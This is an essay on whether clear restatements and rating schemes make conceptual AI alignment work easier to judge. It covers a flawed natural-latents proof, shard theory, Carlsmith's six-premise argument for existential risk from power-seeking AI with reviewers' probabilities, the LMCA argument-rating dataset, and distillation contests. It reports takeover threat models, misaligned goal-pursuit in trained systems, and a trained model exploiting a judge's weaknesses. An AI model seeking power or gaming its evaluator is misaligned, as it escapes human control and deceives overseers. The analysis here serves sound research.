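In its current form, the theorem is that the smallest deterministic error is at most *C* times the smallest stochastic error, where the constant *C* is the same for every distribution of X and Y. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had shown something similar with a constant of 9.

Two other researchers, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, worked through the proof for practice. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), they report that after about 20 hours they found a fatal flaw in one step. Wentworth and Lorell had published that step separately, and the discussion beneath *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025) describes how the flaw was found. Harwood and Gillen had gone through the argument carefully and felt confident of every step. Before trying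 to prove a tighter limit, they looked for numerical evidence for one and found a case that broke the existing limit. One of them spent a full day looking for a numerical error before considering that the theorem might be false. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases and had also blamed numerical error.

The proof scaled everything down until the differences between two distributions were tiny, and then mistakenly used an approximation that requires the ratios between their probabilities to be close to 1. Dividing probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4 by a thousand, for example, makes the difference between them tiny, but one is still four times the other. With Lorell's help, Harwood and Gillen found cases in which the error had no limit. Wentworth and Lorell thought it more than 80% likely that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory.

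The main theorem turned out to be true anyway. Lorell (2026), in *Redux*, proved it in Lean with a constant of 1,771, after about a month of experimenting with language models. Readers soon reduced the constant to 96, and others found that it must be at least 1.948. Lorell considered the proof too ugly to present in prose, so mathematicians can be sure of the result without knowing much about why it holds. One reader had independently written the conjecture in Lean before the proof appeared, and showed that the proof covered that version too. Such a restatement is useful because it makes it much less likely that the computer checked something other than what Lorell intended.

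It didn't settle whether the theorem matters. Wentworth and Lorell had expected it to be the foundation for nearly all their later work on natural latents, but a reader who put a lot of computing into improving the constant thought the theorem wasn't particularly important to the wider programme.

Working through the proof led Harwood and Gillen to the flaw, but understanding each step had only made them confident. They found the flaw because the theorem was exact enough to test on a computer. Someone distilling a verbal argument could spend the same 20 hours and feel just as confident, but would have no calculation to check it with.

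### Shard theory in nine theses

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope developed shard theory, which is stated mostly in words, to explain what an AI system comes to want when developers train it by rewarding some of its behaviour. They think the system is more likely to acquire a collection of separate tendencies, called shards, than a desire for reward itself. Each shard becomes active in situations like the ones that produced it. For example, a baby who has enjoyed juice acquires a shard that favours getting juice when there is some around. The baby wants the juice rather than the signal in its brain that reinforced the habit.

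Chan, writing as LawrenceC, summarised shard theory in nine theses in December 2022, a few months before the review of natural abstractions. He praised the theory's ambition but had reservations about every thesis. His most basic objection was that nobody had precisely defined a shard or explained how to find one in a neural network. Until somebody does, a critic can't show that a particular system has no shards.

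Setting the theses side by side also showed where they might conflict. Shard theorists held that a system's values depend heavily on the order of its experiences, and some added that those values depend little on the design of its network. Shard theorists also held that developers could learn to produce the values they want by choosing the right experiences and rewards. Chan pointed out that the effects of early experience might be chaotic, in which case developers could not plan them.

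He had some evidence from small networks trained to do modular addition, which is arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. One type of network solved the problem with 3 to 5 key frequencies, while another type of similar size used up to 50, so design made a large difference. Networks of the same type, trained on the same data in the same way, also ended up with different frequencies when their random starting points differed. Frequencies aren't values, so this is weak evidence about what values an advanced system would have. But it turned two rather vague theses into something researchers could investigate.

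The longest argument was about the thesis that trained systems don't aim at reward. Chan replied that training selects for systems that get more reward. A system might do well enough on a few tasks by pursuing something that merely accompanies reward, but fewer of these substitutes will work on every task as the tasks become more varied. He therefore expected training to favour systems that pursue reward more directly.

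A defender of Chan's argument made the more cautious claim that systems will pursue something that matches the reward in most familiar situations. For example, a program trained to reach a coin that always lies to the right may learn to go right instead. Turner thought this claim was probably true but not very predictive.

The defender also thought that a system would certainly maximise reward in the situations it had trained on. Turner objected that training can only reinforce what a system has actually done. Suppose a program learning the video game StarCraft could earn a million points by exploiting a glitch with 300 exact moves. It would practically never stumble on the sequence, so training would never reinforce it, and the program would fall far short of the maximum reward even on the game it had trained on.

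During the exchange, Turner gave a 2–5% chance that systems would base their decisions mainly on something very close to reward, and about a 60% chance that they would value reward for its own sake at least somewhat. The two sides didn't reach agreement, but a reader can learn more from those two figures than from the slogan that reward is not the optimisation target.

### Whose theory is it?

Someone who restates a theory may refute a version that nobody holds. Chan warned that he was probably misrepresenting Turner and Pope's group in a few places, although he had talked to Turner several times beforehand and had received substantial feedback from Charles Foster, who also knew the theory well. In the argument about reward, Turner disputed Chan's objection but not his wording of the thesis, which suggests that Turner accepted the wording, though it doesn't mean he endorsed all nine theses.

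Chan did less well with theories he mentioned only for comparison. He contrasted shard theory with Steven Byrnes's model of the brain by saying that shard theorists allow only a few things to be innate. Byrnes replied that he more or less agreed with them about this. Another writer, who had published a series of posts about subagents (the semi-independent parts of a mind), pointed out that the series already contained ideas Chan had presented as distinctive of shard theory. Chan apologised for not having read it. His acknowledgements mention neither of them, so checking with the person described may have made the difference.

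Wentworth also accepted one restatement of his work, and another was never finished. The accepted one came from Nate Soares of MIRI, who had been studying the work independently of the three reviewers. Wentworth had argued that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents are, partly because a market can turn down a guaranteed gain. Soares reduced this to two people and two offers. In one, Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, so Alice refuses. In the other, Alice gains $3 and Bob loses $1, so Bob refuses. Accepting both would have left each of them $2 better off. Soares objected that capable people would notice this, accept both offers and settle up between themselves. He had already made this point several times in abstract terms without getting it across, but Wentworth changed his mind when he saw the example. Wentworth later said that Soares's account of the conversation had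 not misrepresented him in any important way.

Soares tried to do the same for natural abstractions and gave up. He questioned Wentworth throughout a journey of about 36 hours and still couldn't follow some of the mathematics well enough to restate it. He did discover that one theorem worked only for infinitely many variables, and complained that he therefore couldn't use it to reason about windows, since there are finitely many of them. This is close to the reviewers' objection about infinite limits. Even an unfinished distillation can expose a fault, but Soares couldn't tell how much of his remaining confusion came from the theory and how much from the explanation.

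Restating a theory claim by claim can also hide a disagreement. One of the three reviewers later wrote that Wentworth had seemed to agree with most of their points but was still far more optimistic about the programme as a whole, and regretted not making this clearer. The reviewer remained proud of the list of claims, and thought it clearer than any earlier writing on the theory, but doubted that the review overall had had much effect. The reviewers had wanted to correct some newcomers' overly optimistic view of the programme, but people soon talked about natural abstractions much less anyway.

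None of this shows how often synthesis posts work. Chan helped write both of the successful ones, so they may owe a lot to his ability, and Wentworth was unusually willing to admit uncertainty. Such posts also take a great deal of effort. Wentworth had publicly called for distillers, but his two main theorems were available for about a year and a half before anyone wrote out full proofs.

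## Once an argument is laid out clearly, do its readers agree about it?

Readers can agree about how good an argument is and still disagree about its conclusion. Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI gives some evidence about agreement on conclusions, because he stated his argument as a list of premises and many people then put their own probabilities on them. A dataset of objections to philosophical arguments, which a small group of researchers scored by hand, gives evidence about agreement on quality.

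### Six premises and a product

Carlsmith was working at Open Philanthropy when he wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report on whether AI systems might permanently take power from humanity by 2070. In the published version (2022), he sets out what he considers the core argument behind much of the concern about AI. He puts less weight than some earlier writers on a sudden leap in capabilities or on one actor coming to dominate the world, and he tries not to rely on the idea that AI systems maximise a mathematical function.

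The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. In Carlsmith's wording, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) reproduces, they outperform the best humans at tasks that "grant significant power in today's world", such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from having power. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. His premises are, in slightly simplified form:

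1. Timelines: by 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. Incentives: people will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Alignment Difficulty: it will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. High-Impact Failures: some of these systems will seek power in ways that cause at least a trillion dollars of damage.
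5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers all of humanity.
6. Catastrophe: this will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so Carlsmith can multiply them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

A reader who disagrees with the resulting 5% estimate can say which number to change. Someone who accepts everything else but thinks Alignment Difficulty is 80% likely gets about 10%. According to *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*, a shorter distillation of the report, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% a year later.

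### Where the reviewers split

Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, AI researchers and others to review the draft, and published twelve of the reviews. In 2023 it also paid for estimates from superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Reviewers, lowest to highest | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 10% to over 99% | 80% |
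| Incentives | 80% | 20% to 90% | 90% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 0.1% to 80% | 58% |
| High-Impact Failures | 65% | 10% to 95% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | under 1% to 95% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 50% to 98% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.00002% to over 77% | 1% |

The reviewers' ranges for single premises leave out Nate Soares, who merged several premises into one, and an answer on Catastrophe from a reviewer who may have misread the premise. The overall range includes all twelve estimates. The highest is nearly four million times the lowest, and the median is about 3%.

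In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares called the report "clear, extensive, and well-reasoned", but he gave the highest estimate of how likely the catastrophe was, about fifteen times Carlsmith's. He expected civilisation to respond so incompetently that people would fail at alignment even if it weren't especially hard.

Readers can trace these differences to particular premises. The lowest estimate came from the philosopher David Thorstad, and one of the highest from Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress. They nearly agreed about Timelines, the premise about when the technology will arrive, at 75% and 77%. But Kokotajlo's figure was 750 times Thorstad's for Alignment Difficulty and 190 times Thorstad's for Disempowerment. Multiplying their figures for all six premises gives totals that differ by a factor of about two million, and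 those two premises account for a factor of more than 140,000.

The other reviewers didn't disagree at just one point. Nine remain after excluding Soares and the two lowest estimates. Their estimates were closest on Incentives and Catastrophe, where the highest was about twice the lowest. On Timelines and High-Impact Failures, the highest was at least nine times the lowest.

Readers could also agree about the overall risk while disagreeing about the premises. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both put the overall risk at 2%. Wallace thought APS systems were only 10% likely by 2070, but that high-impact failures were 95% likely if the first three premises held. The engineer put these probabilities at 90% and 10%, and was hopeful that early accidents would lead people to correct the problem in time. Someone who saw only their conclusions would think they agreed,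 but new evidence that APS systems were close would probably alarm Wallace much more than the engineer.

### Does the layout change the answer?

Some reviewers objected to the list of premises itself. Soares and Kokotajlo worried about what forecasters call the multi-stage fallacy, in which splitting a prediction into many steps makes the final probability too low. People may forget to assume that the earlier premises are true when they judge a later one, or hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. Lowering six premises from 90% to 80% each cuts the final probability from 53% to 26%. Kokotajlo's own figures for the premises multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%.

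Soares also thought that Carlsmith, who asks how many things must go wrong for catastrophe to happen, could equally have asked how many must go right for humanity to survive. Another reviewer, Eli Lifland, similarly thought that focusing on avoiding catastrophe, rather than on reaching a secure position, led readers towards low estimates. Both versions could be clear, so a distiller who chooses between them may influence readers' answers without misstating anything.

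The premises also left room for interpretation. Several reviewers wanted Carlsmith to be clearer about what counted as planning or strategic awareness. One superforecaster gave separate figures for two definitions of strategic awareness. As a group, the superforecasters gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 but only a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by then. The two terms have different definitions, but Carlsmith wasn't sure that this justified such a large gap.

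### The superforecasters

The superforecasters first made their estimates separately. They then moved to a shared platform where they could question one another, and made their final updates in May 2023. Carlsmith describes the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

Multiplied together, their probabilities for the first three premises come to 42%, compared with his 21%, and those for the last three come to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. In proportion, they differed from him most on Disempowerment, where they gave 5% and he gave 40%. They thought that people would probably build APS systems and have trouble aligning them, but that the trouble would very rarely end with humanity losing power for good.

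The forecasters' six figures multiply to about 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%. Each forecaster may still have been consistent, because the figures are medians, and the product of medians can differ from the median of the forecasters' own products. But the gap is a reason not to treat either 0.2% or 1% as precise.

Carlsmith moved his estimates only slightly towards theirs. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he doubted that their record on short-term questions was much evidence of how well they could forecast 2070, and he already knew that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did. He was particularly reluctant to defer to them about Catastrophe, since whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe is largely a question of ethics. One of the earlier reviewers had given that premise a 50% probability, partly because he thought the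 values of AI systems that escaped correction might be better than human values.

Carlsmith also suspected that much of the disagreement was about how much weight to give each consideration, rather than which considerations mattered. Good forecasters may be especially skilled at weighing considerations, but weights are hard to argue about and may not appear in anything a forecaster writes down. This seriously limits what a clear layout can do. Two people can read the same premises, accept the same reasons for and against each, and still be unable to explain why one ends up at 5% and the other at 40%.

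Other groups have disagreed about AI risk by similar amounts. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* describes a project with 22 participants, in which the worried experts gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptics gave 0.12%. The organisers had chosen people who disagreed, so the gap doesn't show how far apart readers usually are. Carlsmith compares his own case to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where some experts still disagreed with superforecasters after arguing with them. But one participant commented that their subgroup had hardly argued at all. If people never really argued, their continued disagreement is weak evidence about whether clear arguments can bring people to agree.

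### Rating the objection instead

People who can't agree about conclusions may still be able to agree about individual arguments. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, built a dataset on this idea to measure and improve how well AI systems reason about conceptual questions. It is now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). Each item pairs a position with a critique meant to refute it. The position is a claim or an argument, from one line to many pages long. Experts score the critique.

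They think a critique is easier to judge in context. Their example is a debate about utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most good overall. Suppose Alice defends it, and Bob replies that it gives strange results when the amount of good is infinite. It is very hard to say whether utilitarianism is true, but nearly everyone can see that Bob's objection is irrelevant if Alice has said she is discussing only finite cases. If she hasn't, the objection is sensible, though less central than one based on cases where maximising the good seems clearly wrong. Similarly, philosophy textbooks teach arguments more than answers, because both sides of a debate often accept that the same arguments are important.

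The raters give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1. Centrality measures how much weaker the position would be if the claims under attack were false, and strength measures how far the critique refutes those claims. Correctness is the proportion of the critique that is true, and clarity is how precisely a reader can work out what it means. The raters also score dead weight (material that contributes nothing), whether the critique sticks to a single issue, and the critique overall.

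The overall score starts from strength multiplied by centrality. This product is meant to be the proportion of the position that the critique refutes. Suppose a position holds that X and Y are independent, that each is 50% likely, and that either would cause Z, which makes Z 75% likely. If X were false, the probability of Z would fall by one-third, to 50%, so an attack on X has a centrality of one-third. If the critique halves the probability of X, its strength is 0.5, and the product is one-sixth. This matches the direct calculation, because with X at 25% the probability of Z falls by one-sixth, from 75% to 62.5%.

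Raters often differ in how they divide a critique's merit between strength and centrality. One position in the dataset is that people should use approval voting, in which they can vote for as many candidates as they like, because it lets them vote honestly without thinking about tactics. According to one critique, someone who likes A and B almost equally and hates C still has to decide tactically whether to support B as well as A. Four raters gave this critique strengths from 0.55 to 0.94 and centralities from 0.33 to 0.50. Yet their overall scores were all between 0.27 and 0.35, so they agreed fairly closely about how much damage the critique did.

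### Clear and wrong

The dataset includes an argument that claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which philosophers often consider impossible:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". According to another, the second premise does, because if all her beliefs are true, people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do. Three raters scored both critiques.

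| Criterion | "The first premise contains an ought" | "The second premise contains an ought" |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.20, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Clarity | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.90, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Dead weight | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
| Single issue | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
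| Overall | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05 | 0.95, 1.00, 1.00 |

The first critique is wrong because the first premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, so even someone who thinks there are no moral obligations could accept it. The second critique identifies the premise that brings in the moral claim. The first critique is slightly clearer, which made it easy for the raters to agree that it was worthless.

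Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues measure the difference between two sets of scores with a formula that gives half the weight to the overall score and the rest to the other criteria. If the human rater scores a critique below 0.5 for clarity, the formula uses only clarity and the overall score. They reason that a rater who can't tell what a critique means can't reliably say whether it is correct or which part of the position it damages. Raters therefore need a critique to be clear before they can judge it reliably on the other criteria, but a high clarity score doesn't indicate what those judgements will be.

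This rubric also defines clarity more narrowly than ease of reading. A dense but rigorous proof gets a high clarity score even if it takes hours to follow, because a reader can eventually be sure what it means. A distillation that cuts the reading time from six hours to two might not raise the clarity score. The overall score, however, depends partly on the writing. A critique that completely refutes a position might receive only 0.5 if it is unclear, rambling and full of errors, and good writing can raise a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6.

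### How closely did the raters agree?

The 2025 version of LMCA has 951 rated critiques of 442 positions. Emery Cooper rated 946 of them, and five other people each rated fewer. On the 209 critiques that Caspar Oesterheld also rated, his scores differed from Cooper's first scores by an average of 0.139, where 0 would mean identical scores. Scores from GPT-5, the best AI system at the time, differed from hers by 0.208 on the same critiques. Two other raters' scores differed from hers by 0.151 and 0.159.

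The most careful test used 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all the critiques and two more rated some, without seeing one another's scores. They then discussed their disagreements in writing and in two meetings that took seven or eight hours in total. They were supposed to change a score only because of a point about the argument, not merely because others disagreed.

The raters' scores differed from the group's final average by 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and by 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's scores differed from that average by 0.169. These figures slightly overstate the raters' agreement, because each rater's own final scores are part of the average. People who have spent a working day together may also converge for social reasons, whatever their instructions.

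Some of the improvement came before any discussion. Cooper's first scores differed from the final average by 0.123. She rechecked most of them before the meetings, with AI ratings available for comparison, and the difference fell to 0.077. She thought rereading the critiques had helped much more than the AI ratings. Much of the apparent disagreement with other people therefore seems to have been ordinary error that a second reading can correct.

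Most of the large disagreements arose because raters interpreted a text differently or had different views about how much detail a critique needs. Sometimes raters had misjudged what proportion of a critique's claims were correct, which was easy to fix. After the discussion, nearly all the large gaps had shrunk to 0.3 or less. In one case, the raters closely agreed about the strength of a critique even though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was correct. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues had hoped for this kind of agreement, but a single case can't show how common it is.

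Three large disagreements remained. In one, the raters still found each other's interpretation implausible. Another was about whether poverty makes people less free. The position being critiqued was that only interference by other people can restrict someone's freedom. The critique compared a person born without legs to one whose government removes their legs just after birth, and argued that it would be odd to call only the first free to walk. Some raters found this comparison more convincing than others did. Three of the four gave the critique a perfect score for clarity and the fourth gave 0.86, but their scores for its strength ranged from 0.30 to 0.83.

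The third was about a proposal for the state to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by moving households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. Again the raters found it almost perfectly clear, but their overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. They disagreed about whether anyone who made such a proposal would already have taken this objection into account. If so, it added nothing, and if not, it was a serious problem.

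Cooper and colleagues conclude that rating arguments makes judgement much less subjective but not fully objective, and the evidence supports this for their own group. The small differences between their ratings and the enormous range of AI risk estimates are on different scales, so comparing them doesn't show that quality is thousands of times easier to agree about. Two of Carlsmith's reviewers gave overall risks of 0.4% and 0.00002%, which differ by a factor of 20,000 but by less than half a percentage point. The LMCA raters also had a detailed rubric and hours of discussion, while Carlsmith's reviewers had neither. A fairer test would have one group of readers score both the argument and the conclusion of the same text.

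The raters also had a lot in common. Four of the six wrote the paper together, and they had written some of the critiques. Except in some early cases, they rated each critique without seeing its source, but they could often guess whether a person or an AI system had written it. They acknowledge that other raters might have disagreed more about the underlying philosophical questions. An outsider without their training or intuitions might find it much harder to agree with them.

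### Can AI systems judge arguments?

By August 2026, LMCA had grown to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines it with two other tests to measure how well AI systems reason about conceptual questions. LMCA counts for 60% of the index. Another 20% comes from ACCoRD, which checks whether a model's opinions are consistent. For example, a model shouldn't give a higher probability to two claims both being true than to the first being true. The other 20% comes from DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions, including decisions where somebody can predict what the model will do.

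A model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The score therefore measures how closely the two sets of ratings rise and fall together. If a model rated every critique 0.2 too high, that would not lower its score.

Even an ideal judge would score only about 85 on LMCA, because the experts' ratings contain some noise. The other two tests have a ceiling of about 100, so the ceiling for the whole index is roughly 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100, or 91. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues expected models to start reaching the LMCA ceiling in about a year.

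Such a model could help someone who wants to judge conceptual work and has no expert to ask. But a high score would show that the model agrees with these experts, and repeating mistakes they share would raise its score. A perfect score on ACCoRD wouldn't solve this problem, since a model's opinions can be perfectly consistent and all false.

Claude Opus 4, an earlier model, mistakenly gave the first critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument 0.9 overall, when the experts had given it almost nothing. It called the critique "focused" and "devastating", and praised it for noticing the hidden "ought" in the first premise. It was right that the critique was clear, relevant and concise, but it accepted the critique's central claim almost without checking it.

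*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to correct this sort of error by training a smaller model, Qwen 3.6-27B, on the experts' ratings. The researchers asked the model for a single digit from 0 to 9, without any written reasoning. Its rating was the average of the digits, weighted by the probability it gave to each. If it split its probability equally between 4 and 8, for example, its rating was 6. During training, the researchers rewarded it for putting most of its probability near the expert's rating, so that it couldn't get a middling critique right by splitting its probability between 0 and 9.

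They tested the model on critiques it hadn't seen. In one test, 100 of the critiques were worthless, meaning the expert had scored them 0.1 or less.

| Worthless critiques | Number | Average score before training | Scored 0.9 or more before training | Scored 0.9 or more after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Written by people | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The untrained model scored both groups much too high, but it was almost three times as likely to give a near-perfect score to a worthless critique if an AI system had written it. It may have rewarded the fluent, confident style of AI writing as if it were good reasoning. The researchers also point out that the people who built LMCA used AI judges to help choose which AI-written critiques to include, and deliberately looked for some that the judges overrated or disagreed about. The dataset may therefore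 contain an unusual number of AI-written critiques that fool AI judges. The researchers consider this effect fairly weak, since nobody chose the critiques to fool Qwen in particular, but it means that the 29% can't be used to estimate how often such a model would be fooled by AI writing in general.

A model could also have learned to give low ratings to anything that sounded like AI, which would work well on LMCA because most of its AI-written critiques are bad. To check this, the researchers reworded the critiques. The trained model rated the reworded versions almost the same and still did better than the untrained one. Results were less consistent when the critiques were translated into Mandarin. The trained model did worse than the untrained one on the translations for two of the five ways of dividing the data, although longer training on one division greatly improved its ratings in both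 languages.

These tests make it unlikely that the model had just memorised particular phrases, but they can't rule out that it relied on another superficial feature that survives rewording, such as the order of a critique's points. The researchers expect this to become a bigger problem if somebody uses the judge to train another model to write arguments, because the training would reward the second model for exploiting any weaknesses the judge still has.

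### Objections that score zero

Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques in the August 2026 version of LMCA and provided about two-thirds of all the ratings. Tests with other raters suggest her judgements aren't eccentric, but a model trained on this dataset still learns mainly what one careful person thinks of critiques. In 2025, only a small minority of the items were about AI safety or decision theory, so agreement on the dataset as a whole may not be strong evidence of agreement on conceptual alignment work.

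A critique is also easier to judge than a new concept, because it responds to a stated position and a rater can assess how much of that position it refutes. When someone proposes that a trained AI system consists of shards, a reader has to decide whether this is a better way to think about AI systems than the alternatives, including ones nobody has proposed yet. Strength and centrality don't apply to such a proposal, because there is no stated position for it to refute.

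The rubric also deliberately leaves out importance. It tells raters to read each position fairly literally, so if a position claims only that one voting system is harder to manipulate than another, a critique that the first system elects more extreme candidates gets a centrality of zero. This rule probably helps raters agree, because they don't have to guess what else the writer believes. But someone choosing a voting system might care more about the extreme candidates than about anything in the original argument. Similarly, Open Philanthropy's doubt about whether MIRI's early theorems would help make AI safe would get a centrality of zero as a critique of a paper that claimed only to prove those theorems.

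## Have distillation roles and prizes made conceptual work easier to judge?

Wentworth had asked for help explaining conceptual work the year before the review of his theory appeared. In *Call For Distillers* (2022), he wrote that many technical alignment researchers explain their ideas badly, and that even the better ones publish late because a good explanation takes so much work. His example was his own post on natural abstractions, which argued that information repeated in many places is equivalent to information that is relevant at a distance. He had the rough math two months before he published the post, and the delay came from trying to explain it decently. He still didn't think he had explained it very well, and he hadn't yet written a good account of why the result was interesting, so readers had little to help them decide whether it mattered.

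Wentworth had two jobs in mind. An independent distiller works alone, choosing published research and explaining it by saying what the work is for, thinking of new examples, and finding the intuitive story behind an argument. Rob Miles already did something like this in his YouTube videos about alignment research, though for a more popular audience than Wentworth wanted. An adjunct distiller works with one researcher or a small team and regularly writes up their thinking. This saves the researchers time, lets outsiders see more of the work, and may speed up the research if the distiller comes up with good examples. Mark Xu had done this for the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano.

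Wentworth thought the scarce skills were inventing examples while reading mathematics and extracting the intuitive story from a proof. A distiller also has to write or draw clearly, and do most of the interpretive labour for both the researcher and the reader. He expected the main obstacle for adjuncts to be finding somebody to work with.

A distiller working as a researcher's adjunct can ask what the researcher meant, but may find it awkward to publish doubts about a colleague's theory. An independent distiller can criticise freely but is more likely to misread the text. Wentworth's list of what distillers contribute doesn't include criticism. One commenter asked whether distillers should look for mistakes at all, since they would presumably start with claims that people already had some confidence in.

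### The student contest

Less than three weeks later, a student group at UC Berkeley announced a distillation contest for university students. The group is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The contest received 48 entries from 26 universities.

Five people who worked on alignment judged the entries, with two scoring each one. The rubric covered depth of understanding, clarity, concision, originality and accessibility. Judges could add as many points as they liked for a quality the rubric missed, and they also rated each entry from 1 to 10 without using the rubric.

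To correct for harsh and generous judges, the organiser divided each score by that judge's average, so a 50 from a judge who averaged 40 became 1.25. This is fair if every judge gets equally good entries, but with only about 19 entries each, some judges may have had a better batch than others.

Nineteen entries scored above average with both judges. That number alone doesn't show how far the judges agreed, because chance would put about 12 entries in this group if half of all scores were above the judge's average, and about 17 if 60% were. The organiser ranked the 19 by their adjusted scores, added each entry's two places together, and gave the top prizes to the lowest totals. The 17 prizes totalled $9,000: one of $2,500, one of $1,250, six of $500 and nine of $250.

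Adam Khoja, a Berkeley student, won for explaining Wentworth's programme on selection theorems, which are results about the kinds of agents that processes like evolution or training tend to produce. Gabriel Wu of Harvard came second. He explained a paper on small changes to images that make AI systems misclassify them, and experiments can settle most claims on that subject.

Before the contest, a commenter worried that students could easily write distillations that seemed good but contained subtle misunderstandings. Using judges from the field was a sensible precaution against this. But these judges already knew the subject, so when they scored an entry for accessibility, they were guessing how well a newcomer would understand it.

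The organiser measured the contest's success mostly by the talent it found. The contest took the organiser 60 to 80 hours and other people about 70, which seemed worthwhile if a few more people ended up working on AI safety. Most of the five Berkeley entrants were new to the group, and people asked for the winners' names to invite them to events. After consulting Wentworth, the organiser reported that Khoja was at about the right level for SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. The organiser, who hadn't studied computer science, also found the entries helpful, and a couple of other readers agreed. This suggests some readers learned something, but nobody checked whether they could judge Wentworth's programme any better.

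### Courses and jobs

Others tried to train distillers. *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* describes a six-week trial course planned for September 2022, with three to five groups of three or four people. Participants would spend two weeks working out what makes a distillation useful, three weeks studying and explaining a text, and a final week revising their theory. They would get feedback from their own group, which would have discussed the same material for weeks. The organisers said they weren't sure what makes a distillation great, and had rebuilt the course from scratch on Wentworth's advice. AISafety.info, a website that answers questions about AI safety, tried a shorter format, announced in *Join AISafety.info's Distillation Hackathon (Oct 6-9th)*.

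Some organisations also pay people to explain research. FAR AI's *Technical Communications Specialist (Expression of Interest)* advertises a job at a research non-profit with about 12 staff at the time. The listed skills are technical writing, graphic design, presentations and social media. The job resembles Wentworth's adjunct role, but its purpose is to communicate FAR AI's own findings, so outsiders probably shouldn't rely on whoever holds it to point out weak findings.

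### A theory with many explainers

Infra-Bayesianism is a better test of distillation than any single contest because it has had a hired explainer, a prize, a set of exercises and many written introductions. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, developed it to fix a problem with Bayesian theories of learning. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses about the world and updates their probabilities as evidence comes in, but many proofs that it will do well assume that one of those hypotheses is exactly true.

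A real agent can't count on this, partly because the world it has to describe includes the agent. Kosoy explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the agent is "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space". A paradox also arises because an agent that hears a prediction of its own choice can do the opposite.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave part of the world undescribed, because it allows a set of probability distributions instead of one. For example, an agent might hold that the chance of rain is between 10% and 25%, and have no opinion about where in that range it falls. The agent judges each plan by the worst result that the set allows, so it may refuse either side of a bet at odds within that range.

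Learning from evidence is the awkward part. Suppose an urn contains one red ball and two others, each blue or yellow. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, you win. If it isn't, they tell you so, and you win if you correctly guess whether it is red or blue. You have to plan for the worst.

- Before the draw, a plan to guess blue wins with any ball except the red one, so it has a two-thirds chance whatever is in the urn. A plan to guess red wins with red or yellow, and that chance may be only one-third, because there may be no yellow balls. You should plan to guess blue.
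- After you learn that the ball isn't yellow, you might update each possible urn separately. Now blue could have no chance at all, because there may be no blue balls, while red has at least a one-third chance. You would abandon your plan and guess red.

An infra-Bayesian agent sticks to its plan because its update rule keeps track of what it would have won in the cases that didn't happen.

### What readers couldn't judge

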